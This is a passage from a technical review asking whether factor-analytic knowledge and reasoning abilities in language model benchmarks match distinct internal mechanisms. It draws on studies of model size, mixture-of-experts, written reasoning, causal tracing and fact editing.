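A more basic objection applies to all inferences from factors to individuals. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) consider the claim that Einstein would have scored lower on an intelligence test if he had been less intelligent. They argue that a factor analysis supports only the claim that another person, lower on the factor, would probably have scored lower than Einstein did. The analysis treats Einstein's own position on the factor as a constant, so it doesn't show how changing that position would affect his score.

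Height is different because platform shoes can make a person taller, which helps them reach a shelf just as replacing them with a taller person would. Weinberger objected that a factor can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom welcomed the argument because it spelled out the strong assumptions behind factor models. If Weinberger is right, anyone who calls a factor a cause is assuming something about individuals that differences between them cannot establish.

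Peter Molenaar's simulations show that a factor describing differences between people need not match the structure within each person. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues, 2009) describes one in which each simulated person's scores varied over time according to that person's own structure, which had one to four factors. A single factor was still enough to describe the differences between people. In another simulation, people's scores on the group's factor had low and sometimes negative correlations with scores from their individual structures. Conversely, even if everyone has the same one-factor structure, differences between people's average scores can follow any pattern.

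Real people show a similar mismatch. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020), 101 young adults did nine memory and speed tasks on about 100 days each. A measure of how evenly the tasks share one common component, with a maximum of 3, was 2.93 for differences between people. For one person's variation from day to day, it averaged 2.08, and only 1.06 after the researchers removed practice effects and other slow trends. With those trends removed, correlations between people mostly predicted someone's daily score on a task no better than that person's own average did.

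A language model's weights do not change from day to day, so researchers cannot study its daily variation as they can a person's. Interpretability researchers have a better option, which is to weaken a supposed knowledge mechanism in one model by ablation. They can then check whether its benchmark scores change in the same pattern as when they switch to a model that is lower on the knowledge factor. They would have to repeat this in several models, because a mechanism in one model need not exist in another. Molenaar's simulated people differed in structure, and models from different developers may too.

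The comparison with human populations is weaker because language models are not developed independently. Krakauer notes that their scores can rise together without a shared mechanism, since developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much of the same text as its rivals and tune it with known benchmarks in mind. The general factor is also stronger in language models than in people. Ilić and Gignac obtained 0.94 on a common index of its strength, compared with values in the mid to high 0.80s for humans. Their tests had a median of 300 questions, and tests that long, which would tire people, give more reliable scores. Ilić and Gignac doubt that test length fully explains the difference.

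### Model size and the general factor

Model size is an obvious candidate for the source of the general factor, and it is easy to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BBH. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The logarithm of a model's parameter count explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is best understood as a proxy for model size.

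Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly:

f = w log n + u

x = Λf + ε

As before, f is a model's list of factors, Λ the loadings and x its scores. The number of parameters is n, w gives how strongly each factor rises with size, and u is whatever size does not explain. Accuracy also tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, starting near the level of guessing and flattening near 100%. Kearns therefore replaces each score b, where c is the score expected from guessing, with a rescaled version of

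log[(b − c)/(1 − b)]

This model's three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so none is dominant. Roughly, the first covers counting and simple parsing, the second sarcasm and common-sense judgement, and the third problems that require keeping track of many steps.

These results do not show that size is the general factor. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So transforming the scores, rather than accounting for size, had broken up the dominant factor. Kearns separately subtracted from each score the value predicted from size alone, and the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. On average, the structured model predicted scores on held-out tasks better than principal components did, but the difference could easily have been due to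 chance.

The share of the main factor that size explains varies widely between studies. Kearns reports 25% for Ilić and Gignac's data and about half for Burnell and colleagues' largest factor. In *CogBattery* (2026), which compares language models with people on cognitive tasks, the share was about 64% across 54 models. Size clearly explains a large part of the main factor, but not all of it. Parameter count also leaves out other kinds of scale, such as the amount of training text.

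Even if a factor tracked model size perfectly, that would not identify a mechanism, because a larger model has more of every part, whether or not those parts are specialized. Most BBH tasks are reasoning puzzles, so Kearns's data was very unlikely to reveal a knowledge factor. Kearns makes no causal claim and suggests interpretability experiments on the relevant circuits as future work.

### Deep and contingent readings

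Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, each needing separate work to improve. Customers want all of them, so developers work on them all, and the scores rise together. Both worlds would produce roughly the same benchmark data.

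AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent reading. Early large language models fit the deep reading, because they learned to predict ordinary web text and went on to beat specialized systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI treats the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests testing whether scores on an unusual new benchmark still follow the general factor. However, outsiders cannot tell what would be unusual for a model because they do not know what is in its training data.

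The two readings concern what developers must do to improve a model. If every model had separate mechanisms for recall and reasoning, but simply making models larger improved both together, developers would still seem to be in the deep world. Answering Epoch AI's question would therefore not show whether recall and reasoning are separate inside a model.

### Factors as a guide to mechanisms

A defender of factor analysis can reply that factors still help researchers decide where to look for mechanisms. Krakauer proposes testing whether the same benchmarks cluster in every period once the general factor is removed. If they do, the clusters probably reflect how models compute; if not, they reflect the particular models in the dataset. The remaining correlation between GSM8K and GPQA was stable, at −0.74 among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and −0.77 among those from the next six months,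 but the correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Krakauer takes the stable pattern as a likely sign of a real division inside transformers.

That conclusion is too strong because each period includes at most eight models. Removing a general factor also automatically creates negative correlations. With five tests that contribute equally, the remaining correlations average about −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24 across all periods. A stable cluster could also come from developers' stable habits. In the made-up population of models without separate parts, the two factors would last as long as size and reasoning training kept varying independently.

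Factors can still help researchers choose which models to compare. Two models with the same general score but very different positions on a second factor make a good pair for ablation, since any difference in their parts is less likely to reflect overall strength. But it is risky to use factors to decide whether to look for separate parts at all. In the two made-up populations, a researcher who did this would search the models that have no separate parts and soon discover the mistake through ablation. They would never search the models that do have separate parts, and they couldn't detect that mistake from the scores.

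## What moves knowledge scores and reasoning scores apart

Developers decide how many parameters a model has, how much text to train it on, whether it writes out its reasoning and how readily it declines to answer. Any choice that shifts one score more than the other could create a second factor, as size and reasoning training did in the made-up population of models without separate parts.

### Fast and slow answers

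One way to separate knowledge from reasoning is to ask every question twice. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, put about 14,000 MMLU questions to 15 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the fast answer, the model had to output a single letter and nothing else. For the slow answer, it first wrote out a long chain of thought. They then defined

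knowledge = fast accuracy

reasoning = slow accuracy − fast accuracy

The second quantity can be negative, because reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, corrected 29.9% of its wrong fast answers but changed 32.8% of its right ones to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 50.0%.

The gain from slow answers depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the 15 models, it was 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but only 0.5 in biology and medicine. Slow answers were slightly worse in history (−1.4) and political science (−3.0). This roughly fits the distinction between knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has never learned a historical fact usually can't work it out.

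Size had a much stronger effect on fast answers. Between the Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, fast accuracy rose by 25.6 points, while the gain from slow answers rose by 5.4. Between the Llama models with 1 billion and 70 billion, the increases were 46.0 and 1.2. Yang and colleagues conclude that size improves knowledge more than reasoning. (Their closing section states the opposite, but their figures support the first version.)

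The assumption that a fast answer is pure recall is weak, because a model can also reason internally before it outputs the answer letter. The Llama results show how much this could matter. The mathematics columns combine five MMLU subjects, weighted by number of questions.

| Llama 3 model | All subjects, fast | All subjects, slow | Mathematics, fast | Mathematics, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 35.1% | 35.1% | 26% | 32% |
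| 3 billion | 52.4% | 55.9% | 38% | 59% |
| 8 billion | 60.3% | 65.7% | 43% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 81.1% | 82.4% | 67% | 84% |

In mathematics, the smallest model's fast answers were hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing, while the largest model got two thirds right when answering with only a letter. From the smallest model to the largest, slow accuracy in mathematics rose by 52 points and fast accuracy by 42. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, about 80% of the improvement is therefore in knowledge. Some of that 80% may really be knowledge, if larger models had memorized more of the test questions or know more formulas. But calculating without writing out the steps and ruling out implausible options would also raise the fast score.

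A second problem with subtracting one score from the other is that a model with a high fast score has few errors left to correct. The 8-billion and 70-billion Llama models corrected similar shares of their wrong answers (40.0% and 38.1%), and the larger model was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one (7.2% against 17.3%). Yet the smaller model gained 5.4 points and the larger one only 1.3. If the larger model had kept its own rates but started from the smaller one's fast score, it would have gained about 11 points. The apparently weak effect of size on reasoning is therefore partly a result of measuring reasoning by subtraction.

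Yang and colleagues also compared activity in the two modes, layer by layer, in one Qwen and one Llama model. Activity was similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher layers, and they interpret this as recall in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But one prompt requires a letter and the other a paragraph, so the higher layers might differ only because they prepare different outputs. The comparison also involved no ablation, so it cannot show that either group of layers causes either ability.

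Wang and colleagues found a similar effect of size with ordinary benchmark scores. Within model families, knowledge scores rose more consistently with parameter count than reasoning scores did. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the largest model scored much higher than the smallest on knowledge but only modestly higher on reasoning. The researchers warn that larger models may also differ in training data and design, so size may not be the only cause.

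### Storage and computation

Size should help knowledge scores more than reasoning scores, because a model that learns how to add can apply the same procedure to any pair of numbers, but it has to store each unrelated fact separately. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of an organization's founding year. If any of about 500 years is plausible, the answer contains about 9 bits of information (log₂ 500). *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled experiments that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, one founding year would take up four or five parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, more than the estimated content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

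Li wrote a test of 1,400 facts, from well-known ones to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists, and excluded questions whose answers a model could derive by a rule. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. This figure is probably too high, because Li discarded questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours questions that rank models in the expected order.

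More surprisingly, among models of the same size, accuracy on Li's test rose with release date by only 0.0013 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to distinguish from zero. On general benchmarks such as MMLU, newer models match much larger old ones, and one estimate is that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that applied to obscure facts, accuracy on Li's test should have risen by 0.0129 a month. Better training methods therefore seem to have improved other abilities, while recall of obscure facts still depends on size. Size and release date could then play the same roles as size and reasoning training in the made-up population.

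Li explains the difference by assuming that a model's parameters are divided into one share for facts, one for procedures such as reasoning, and one for language. The test did not involve examining the inside of any model. The same results could arise if every parameter helped with all three, as long as facts were harder to compress than procedures.

Mixture-of-experts models allow a more controlled comparison. In this design, which many leading models use, several networks called experts replace each MLP layer, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Developers can add experts to increase the total number of parameters without increasing the number active for any one token. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained such models and ordinary "dense" ones, in which every parameter is active, to memorize made-up phone books. The largest phone book a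 model could learn depended on its total parameters. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many.

Extra experts helped much less when the task was to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points. Accuracy instead rose with the number of active parameters, which in these models depended on width (the length of the vectors that pass between layers). Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a one-layer model needs a minimum width to decide whether a two-step path connects two points, however many experts it has.

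The pattern carried over to language models trained on about 65 billion tokens. Scores on TriviaQA and similar tests followed the total number of parameters, but mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models of the same total size on common-sense and mathematics tests. When Jelassi and colleagues compared models that predicted unseen text equally well, the mixture-of-experts models scored higher than the dense ones on factual questions and about the same on reasoning.

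Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that memorization kept improving with more parameters, but reasoning was best at a particular ratio of training tokens to parameters. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better.

In these experiments, adding experts improves recall but does little for reasoning, which is close to a single dissociation. None of them raised reasoning while leaving recall unchanged, as a double dissociation would require, and making a dense model wider improves both. The experiments also don't show that the extra experts are used only for facts, because a task that needs more storage will benefit from extra parameters even if both tasks use the same ones.

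Developers with a fixed computing budget also have to choose between a larger model and more training text. The usual approximation is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models at nine compute budgets and found that, for the same compute, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for code. At the smallest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer could train 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or 200 million parameters on 5 billion.

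The training text could explain why the best model size was larger for factual questions than for code, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied both shares at the smallest compute budget. More code in the training text increased the best model size for code, but at equal shares it was still larger for factual questions. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning, which is imperfect because programming also requires a model to remember functions and libraries. Factual questions also favoured larger models most strongly at small compute budgets, so this effect may matter less for today's leading models.

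### Written reasoning and recall

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, asking models to write out their reasoning mainly affected their reasoning scores. It raised the reasoning score of 14 of the 16 models, with a median change of 3.6 points. It raised the knowledge score of nine, with a median change of 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. But all of the knowledge tests were multiple choice, and the result is different when a model has to produce the fact itself.

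Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested models on MATH and on TriviaQA without answer options. They turned off written reasoning by forcing the reasoning section of the output to be empty.

| Model | TriviaQA, off | TriviaQA, on | MATH, off | MATH, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 25.9% | 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 71.6% | 85.8% |
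| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 65.5% | 64.9% |

Written reasoning raised the Olmo model's scores by about 14 points on both tests. The true effect on MATH may be larger, because a model with an empty reasoning section can still write steps in its answer. That might also explain why two of the models did so well on MATH with reasoning off. Even so, gains of 14 or 15 points on trivia are hard to reconcile with the idea that recall is a single lookup that either succeeds or fails.

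*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini models and a Qwen model on two sets of difficult factual questions, and written reasoning helped on both. The paper found little evidence that it helped because some questions involve several steps. Most of the questions asked for a single fact. In SimpleQA-Verified, which labels the questions that need several steps or some reasoning, those questions did not benefit more than the others, though there were only about 100 of them.

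Gekhman and colleagues found two ways that writing helps a model recall facts. The first is by adding computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% for the model's own reasoning. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered and not just the switch to reasoning mode. Very long filler was counterproductive, though. When the model had up to 100 tries at each question, filler never matched real reasoning.

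The other way reasoning helps is by bringing up related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. To test whether such facts help, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured over repeated tries. Recalled facts can also mislead a model when they are false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the recalled facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that gap is due to question difficulty, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

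A model can fail to recall a fact because it never stored it or because it stored it but could not retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these two causes for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could usually supply it. They then asked about each fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at that club.

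In the Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion. Retrieval did not improve in the same way, and failures to retrieve stored facts made up a larger share of the errors in larger models. Leading models such as GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall between a quarter and a third of them. With written reasoning, reasoning-trained models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Size therefore mainly affects how much a model stores, while written reasoning mainly affects what it can retrieve. This is compatible with Li's finding that recall still depends on size, because many of Li's facts are much more obscure than those on Wikipedia.

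Calderon and colleagues also suggest why Wang and colleagues saw so little effect on knowledge. Most models did worse in the reverse direction, from the club to the band, but not on multiple-choice questions. Seeing the right answer among the options may help in some of the same ways as writing out related facts. That would also explain why slow answers improved history scores so little in Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice test.

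Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, can also improve recall. Developers mostly use it to teach mathematics and coding, but Ma and Hewitt used it to train GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions. The model's TriviaQA score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and its score on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA, a test of more obscure facts, its score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. This suggests that the training mainly improved access to facts the model already had. Its score on MATH also rose, although the training included no mathematics. How the training worked is unclear. The model's reasoning became only slightly longer, and it often reached the right answer sooner.

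Written reasoning and this kind of training can thus raise both scores, so they would strengthen the general factor in a table where only some models use them. They could also contribute to a second factor, because written reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 55 points on MATH but only 15 on TriviaQA.

### Guessing and abstaining

A knowledge score also depends on what a model does when it doesn't know. Suppose that two models can each recall the answers to 50 of 100 questions. One guesses at the other 50 and gets five right, while the other declines to answer them. A common scoring rule is

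score = correct answers − λ × wrong answers

where λ sets the penalty for being wrong. Another rule ignores unanswered questions and counts the share of attempted answers that are right. The ranking of the two models depends on the rule.

| Scoring rule | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 55 | 50 |
| One point off for each wrong answer (λ = 1) | 10 | 50 |
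| Share of attempted answers that are right | 55% | 100% |

Li uses no penalty and warns that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge in models with heavy safety training. Other penalties changed the estimates for individual models but left the overall relationship with model size intact. Calderon and colleagues exclude unanswered questions and answers too vague to grade. These made up less than 5% of responses, so excluding them made little difference.

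A model's willingness to guess could shift its scores on every open-ended test of facts in the same direction. If this willingness varied between developers' models and mattered less on reasoning tests, scores on the factual tests would correlate more strongly with one another, and an analyst might find a "knowledge" factor even among models that had stored exactly the same facts. Similarly, if ablating part of a model made it decline more questions, its knowledge score would fall even if it had lost no facts.

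## How a model recalls a fact

When a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", the answer has to come from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. The answer also has to reach the last token position, "of", within one forward pass. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers explained in some detail how this happens in older models such as GPT-2 XL. Later work keeps the outline of that explanation but suggests that recall is less like a single lookup.

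### MLP layers as memories

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each one works like a table of keys and values:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the vector at one token position. The formula sums over the layer's neurons and omits a constant term. Training gives each neuron i a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key, and f turns negative matches into zero. If x matches the first key with a strength of 2, the second with 0.5, and all the others negatively, the layer adds 2v₁ + 0.5v₂ to the residual stream.

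To see what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each key. Graduate students read these texts and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was often just a shared last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. The researchers also converted each value into a prediction of the next word. In the upper layers, this prediction matched the actual next word of the text that best matched the value's key in up to 3.5% of cases, against 0.0004% by chance.

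A pattern such as "television shows" is not a fact. Single neurons also rarely determined what a layer contributed. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. The idea that MLP layers act as memories has still lasted, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites later studies that probed and edited facts as strong evidence that MLP layers store them.

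### Tracing and editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so that the model usually loses the answer. In the third run they add the same noise but put back one vector from the clean run, at one layer and one token position. Then

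effect of the vector = P(Paris, with noise and the vector restored) − P(Paris, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in this example), recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the last position.

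They tested this by rewriting facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one weight matrix W in one MLP layer, the matrix that holds the values:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The key k* is now the activity of all the layer's neurons at the last token of the subject, averaged over several texts, rather than the key of one neuron. The researchers use optimization to find the value v*, a vector that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Rome". Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, so the layer outputs the new value for "Eiffel Tower". The matrix C summarizes the layer's activity on ordinary text, and including it helps keep other facts mostly unchanged.

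On 7,500 false statements, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one essentially every time, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model generated text stating that Curie "was known for inventing the first vaccine". However, the edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output when prompted for Seattle's landmark. Calderon and colleagues found that most models recall facts less well in reverse, which suggests the same asymmetry.

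### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing does not explain how the model retrieves the Eiffel Tower's city rather than one of its many other properties. Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), using GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with about 1,200 correctly completed prompts for each. They blocked attention from the last position to certain earlier positions, in several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Based on these and further experiments, they describe recall as three steps.

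The first is enrichment, in which the early MLP layers add information about the Eiffel Tower to the residual stream at "Tower". To measure this, Geva and colleagues translated the vector at the last subject token into its 50 highest-scoring words and calculated the share that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. Enrichment doesn't depend on the question here, because a token position receives information only from earlier positions, and "is in the city of" comes after "Tower".

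Next, information about the relation, "is in the city of", reaches the last position. Attention heads in the upper layers then use it to extract the matching attribute from the subject's enriched vector. In 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2 XL, the model's answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When an attention layer extracted the answer, that answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent word.

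Some attention heads also store facts. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. These percentages are rough because translating weights and intermediate vectors into words is approximate, especially in early layers. The evidence from blocking attention does not depend on that translation.

### Several routes to one answer

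Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that the third step is looser than a precise query from the last position that returns one answer. They studied Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Since every part of the model adds its output to the residual stream, they could estimate how much each part directly raises the score of each word. They also split each attention head's contribution into what comes from the subject and what comes from the relation.

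Subject heads read from "Eiffel Tower" and raise the scores of words associated with it, whatever the prompt asks. For example, on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head still raises "basketball". Relation heads read from "is in the city of" and raise the scores of many cities, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both. At the last position, MLP layers also raise the scores of many cities, but they don't raise the right one more than the others. The sum of these contributions might look like this, with made-up scores.

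| | Paris | France | iron | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Based on the subject alone, Paris and France have equal scores, and based on the relation alone, Paris ties with London and Rome. Because a model converts scores to probabilities exponentially, a lead of 2 in the total score makes Paris about seven times (e²) as likely as the next-highest words. In the real model, wrong words that matched only the subject or only the relation ranked high, as this account predicts. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, hand-written set of facts and examined other models only briefly. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

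Ablation is harder to interpret when a model has several routes to one answer. If researchers removed half of the relation's contribution in the example, Paris would still come first (3 against 2 for France), so accuracy would not fall even though the removed parts contribute to the answer. One-step recall also combines two pieces of information from the prompt, as in the sum above, so combining information cannot by itself distinguish reasoning from recall.

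### Attention's part in recall

These older models store most of what they know about a subject in their MLP layers, but recalling a fact also requires attention heads to bring the relation and the answer to the last position. Removing those heads could make a model fail a trivia test even if its MLP layers still held all the facts. Reasoning also requires a model to move information between positions, so researchers cannot separate it from knowledge just by assigning MLP layers to knowledge and attention to reasoning.

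Later studies mostly support this outline. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls it canonical. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites in every language model tested, with early layers active at the subject's tokens and middle-to-late layers active at the end of the prompt. In LLaVA-style models, which add image input to a language model, only the late site was active. This suggests that an image of a subject does not trigger the early lookup that the subject's written name triggers.

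The division between MLP layers and attention seems to vary more across models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLP layers are key to storing facts in GPT-style models, but in Qwen-based models the facts are concentrated more in attention. Fartale and colleagues found their double dissociation in a Qwen model, so it may not hold in other model families.

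The enrichment step also looks less uniform than it did in 2023. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the smallest set of layers that a subject's vector must pass through for the model to recall a given fact. The sets were often small, with gaps between the layers, and every layer left in a set was necessary. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found that a few neurons in early layers often give access to many facts about one person or thing, though not for every person or thing they tested.

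### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as confirmation that they had found where GPT-2 XL stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

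ROME's average score at layer 6 is 99%, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with three other editing methods. They also tried erasing or strengthening a fact, where its location should matter more. Across all these combinations, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Their tentative explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A strong change in one layer can override what the others have added to the residual stream. Causal tracing could still correctly locate information about a fact during a forward pass. But a successful edit can't confirm that location, because it shows only that a layer can supply the fact, not that the layer supplied it before the edit. Similarly, if researchers improve a model's reasoning by changing some part, that part may not be where the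 model normally reasons.

### One fact in different tasks

Most of these experiments tested each fact only by having the model complete a sentence. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether a model relies on the same parts to recall a fact when the task changes. For a fact such as France's capital, the model might have to complete a sentence, fill a gap, answer an open question, choose the right option, choose the wrong option, or judge whether a statement is true.

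They first tracked 230 facts across 105 copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at different points in its training. If the model keeps each fact in one store, a fact it can retrieve in one task should also be available in any other task it has already learned. This prediction failed for 47.9% of 1,031 combinations of fact and task, and for 50.3% in a version with 32 billion parameters.

A single store could still produce some of these failures, because a weak memory may be enough to recognize an answer but not to produce it. The results partly fit this explanation. Facts that a model could already retrieve in a recognition task, such as multiple choice, carried over on time to tasks other than true-or-false judgements in only 3–42% of cases. The range was 40–90% for facts the model could retrieve when it had to produce the answer.

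The second experiment is harder to explain by weak memories. For each combination of fact and task, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, which is a set of on–off switches for the model's MLP neurons and attention heads. They looked for a small set of parts with three properties:

- Switching the set off harms the model's answer on that task.
- It has little effect on the same fact in other tasks, or on other facts in the same task.
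- Copying the set's activity into a run where placeholder tokens replace the subject brings the answer back.

They found such sets in four models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters. When OLMo-2-7B recalled countries' official languages, switching off a set lowered accuracy by 29–89% on its own task and by no more than 8% on other tasks. Copying a set's activity recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost when placeholders replaced the subject. The researchers measured these effects on wordings they had not used to train the masks.

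Each task has a set of neurons whose masking harms that task and mostly spares the others, so these are double dissociations between ways of asking for the same fact. A difference in the strength of one shared memory would not produce them. But the training rewarded masks for affecting only their target, and there were very many neurons to select from. The experiment therefore shows that selective sets exist, but not that the model naturally divides its knowledge this way. Elhelo and colleagues also note that other parts may contribute to a fact without appearing in its mask, and that they tested mainly well-known facts.

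If ablation can affect open and multiple-choice questions about the same fact differently, then a dissociation between recall and reasoning prompts may partly reflect their format. Fartale and colleagues' reasoning prompts supplied facts for the model to use, while their recall prompts did not, so the prompts differed in more than the ability they tested. A better test would measure each ability in several formats and check whether ablation impairs the same ability in all of them. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model relied on largely different parts to recall a fact in a two-step question than in a direct one.

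Their results also help explain why written reasoning improves recall. In tests of Gemma-2-9B on which country a landmark is in, switching off a task's own set of parts lowered accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Switching off the most damaging set from another task lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% with written reasoning. A model that writes before answering therefore seems to reach a fact through several sets of parts, which may be how it recovers some of the stored facts that Calderon and colleagues found it could not recall directly.

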